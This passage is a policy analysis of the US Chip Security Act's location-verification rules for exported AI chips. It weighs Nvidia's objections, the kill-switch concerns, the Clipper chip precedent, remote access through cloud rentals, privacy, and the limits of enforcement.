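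One lawmaker's recollection is weak evidence by itself, but other evidence supports it. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have demonstrated the signal-delay method on Nvidia's H100. In May 2025, Reuters cited two people who said that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips. Google controls its data centres and has no reason to deceive itself, so its example shows only that tracking works when the chips' owner cooperates.

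The industry's fairer complaint is that the technology is untested. Trade associations want engineers to validate it at a global scale before any law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can test a system globally without deploying it. The bill would already let Commerce avoid this problem by starting with pings in the few countries where smuggling is most common and using audits elsewhere. Another objection is that some data centres have no outside connection and could never reply to a ping, but the bill would also let their owners use audits or signed statements instead.

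Nvidia's own software has also weakened the argument that chips can't be tracked. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several sites. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling. Asked again in October 2026, the company replied that diversion was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had at home.

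The position changed within weeks. On 30 November, just before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia announced what Dille describes as an expansion of its export control and national security work (*Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, 2026). Faisal reports that Nvidia will require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, whose main business is renting out AI chips, to adopt Fleet Intelligence. The software can track processors for American government audits.

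This is a bigger step than anything the bill has achieved so far, but it is a condition Nvidia sets for its own customers and can drop. It also covers only neoclouds, so a smuggler who buys through another kind of front company might never have to install the software. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

The "drop in the bucket" claim is doubtful too. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. In Koopmanschap and Barten's more recent data, China has at least 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If a typical smuggled chip is about as fast as an H100, one year's smuggling would equal roughly an eighth of that figure, which is a substantial share. Both numbers are rough, and China may have many chips that researchers haven't counted.

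### Kill switches, back doors and China's objections

Nvidia has publicly opposed chip controls more on security grounds than on feasibility. In August 2025 it published a statement with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A back door is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. Nvidia argued that either would give hackers a single weakness to attack in hospitals, banks and power systems, and that customers would stop trusting American technology. It accepted optional software that the owner controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

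China was already raising the same fear. At the end of July 2025, its regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market, only about two weeks after the US government had let sales resume. The regulators cited unnamed American experts who said that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips (Fortune, 2025). Within days, a senior American official confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips to track them better, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

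That sequence shows that a control can reduce sales before it exists. Sales could also fall in other countries, whose governments may not want the US to have control over chips in their data centres. Chinese chip makers could then market their chips as free of US control.

Supporters reply that a ping is neither a back door nor a kill switch. They are right about the technology, since a ping confirms roughly where a chip is but can't read the chip's work, slow it down or turn it off. But the CAIS Action Fund overstates the Act's protections when it says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Under the June text, nothing in the section may be construed to *direct* Commerce to require one, which is weaker than a ban. The same list also preserves any other enforcement powers the department has.

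The worry about what comes next also has some basis. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the bill put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Officials or companies would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Supporters of that bill could not say, as they can of pings, that it involves no kill switch, because a chip that needs permission to run does have one in the sense that Nvidia and China object to.

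### The Clipper chip

Opponents of the Act compare it with the Clipper chip, the American government's best-known attempt to build a control into hardware. The Clinton administration announced Clipper in April 1993, during the fight over encryption exports. The National Security Agency had designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen in. Each chip had its own key. Two government agencies would each keep half of a copy of the key, and would hand over their halves when investigators had legal authority for a wiretap.

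The scheme failed in large part because it was voluntary. Customers who wanted private calls had little reason to choose a product to which the government held a key when programs such as PGP offered strong encryption without one. Foreign buyers had even less reason. The encryption method was also secret, so outside experts couldn't check it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the encryption and defeat the wiretap. The data that let the police identify a chip's key had a check value of only 16 bits, so a computer could work through the 65,536 possibilities by trial and error. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and officials gave up on the chip within about three years.

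The CAIS Action Fund gives three reasons why location checks are different: they need no new hardware, they can't read anyone's data, and companies would run them in the open. These differences are real, but they concern how objectionable the control is. Clipper's history suggests that buyers' alternatives also matter. Anyone could download PGP for free, whereas a company that needs tens of thousands of leading AI chips has very few suppliers. If the law required the control on all American chip exports, buyers also couldn't choose an Nvidia chip without it.

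Clipper is a closer precedent for FlexHEG, since owners would have to trust FlexHEG's guarantee processor with everything going in and out of the chip. FlexHEG's designers seem to have learned from the problem with Clipper's secrecy. Ansari notes that they recommend open-source designs for the core of the processor, so that outsiders could look for flaws like the one Blaze found.

### Knowing where a chip is but not who uses it

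If a Chinese company rented 10,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre, it could perform 10^25 operations in about a month. A location check would find nothing wrong, because no chips would have been smuggled and every chip would correctly report that it was in Malaysia.

The American rule of 19 November 2026 is an attempt to close this gap through licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills considered alongside the Chip Security Act, also targets remote access.

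To follow such a rule, a data-centre operator has to find out who its customers are, who owns them and whether any of them are renting for someone else. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud companies raised the same know-your-customer problem. A chip can sign a message with a secret key, but the signature doesn't show whether the engineer using the chip works for a company in Beijing.

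Huizenga's June text only partly addresses remote use. Commerce would have to study mechanisms for detecting whether someone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but would then have to require mechanisms only for diversion. Location checks still help a little with remote use. A government that knows a chip is in an allied country knows whose courts can order the operator to open its customer records. It can also make the operator cut off a customer, which is impossible once the chip is inside China.

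### Old chips and foreign chips

A new rule is hard to apply to chips that owners already have. The Act's main requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Commerce could also verify the location of chips exported earlier, but it would have less information if those chips had no location-verification mechanism. Supporters answer that a software update could add location checks to existing chips such as the H100. An honest owner might install the update, but a smuggler who already has the chips won't unless it comes with another update the chips need.

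Old chips matter less each year as faster ones replace them, so this delay is mainly a reason to start early. Compute thresholds had no such delay, since a government could apply one to the next training run as soon as the law took effect.

Foreign chips are a more lasting problem. American export law can set conditions for Nvidia's products, but not for a chip that a Chinese company designs and makes at home. The June text requires Commerce to assess foreign competitors every year. The department could waive any of the Act's requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers hadn't dealt with the volume of untracked foreign chips. To issue a waiver, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

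The CAIS Action Fund argues that tracking would help American companies compete. Without it, the government has to choose between blocking sales to any country with a smuggling problem and accepting the smuggling. With tracking, Commerce could approve more sales to those countries, which would then have less reason to buy Chinese chips. In line with this argument, the bill would have Commerce recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. The argument holds as long as American chips are available and clearly better, but once a foreign alternative is nearly as good, buyers with something to hide will be the first to switch.

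### Smaller training runs

Better algorithms weaken a chip-counting rule as they weaken a compute threshold, because losing track of even a few hundred chips eventually becomes serious.

A location rule doesn't depend on a number of operations, so Commerce wouldn't have to revise it each time researchers found a way to train a model with less compute. It would also still limit the number of chips an embargoed country had for other work, including experiments and running finished models. This would help slow a rival country's AI industry, but it wouldn't do much to ensure that nobody trains one particular dangerous model.

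### Tampering and privacy

Anyone who smuggles a chip has a strong reason to interfere with its location check. But the smuggler has to defeat a device, perhaps many thousands of times, while a developer can misreport its compute by altering some records. The June text would require Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating the checks on a large scale. That is the right thing to estimate, because a control can be worth having even if a determined laboratory could defeat it on one chip.

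Supporters add that a missing response is useful too, because it signals that someone should go and look for the chip. This works only if the exporter must report the missing response to the government. The March text would have required companies to report when a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's location, but under the June version, the rule only "may" include such a requirement. This small change in wording could remove much of the value of the checks.

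The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that the Act could create new vulnerabilities in American chips, because any added software gives attackers another target. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the checks would use functions that chips already have for proving their configuration to a remote computer. Using existing functions reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Under the June text, Commerce must give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms.

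On privacy, the group points out that data-centre operators already record each chip's power use and temperature, which reveal more about the owner's work than the chip's location does. Its estimate that a ping would place a chip within about 50 miles may be optimistic. A signal in optical fibre covers that distance, about 80 kilometres, in 0.4 milliseconds, but the Tokyo chip in IAPS's example took more than ten times as long to answer a ping from Osaka. Commerce would need a landmark server close to almost every data centre to get such precision. It doesn't need that precision to learn which country a chip is in, and a less precise location is better for privacy.

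The group's assurance that location data would stay with companies is less reliable. Under the June text, Commerce could choose to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman would require this record because it could later help inspectors verify a treaty. The record might also worry foreign customers.

### A law that lasts

Unlike Biden's compute threshold, the Chip Security Act would be a statute, so a new president could not cancel it alone. But the June text would let the Commerce Department choose the mechanisms, decide whether companies must report failures, and waive the requirements altogether. In 2025, the department told its officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, even though the rule was binding. Doing the same with a statute would be harder to defend, but a department that doesn't want to use a law can usually delay carrying it out.

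Enforcement also needs people. Transformer says the Bureau of Industry and Security has extremely constrained resources and has found it almost impossible to stop smuggling. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would add work for ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress. Pings might help them identify which chips to ask about, but someone would still have to find the missing ones.
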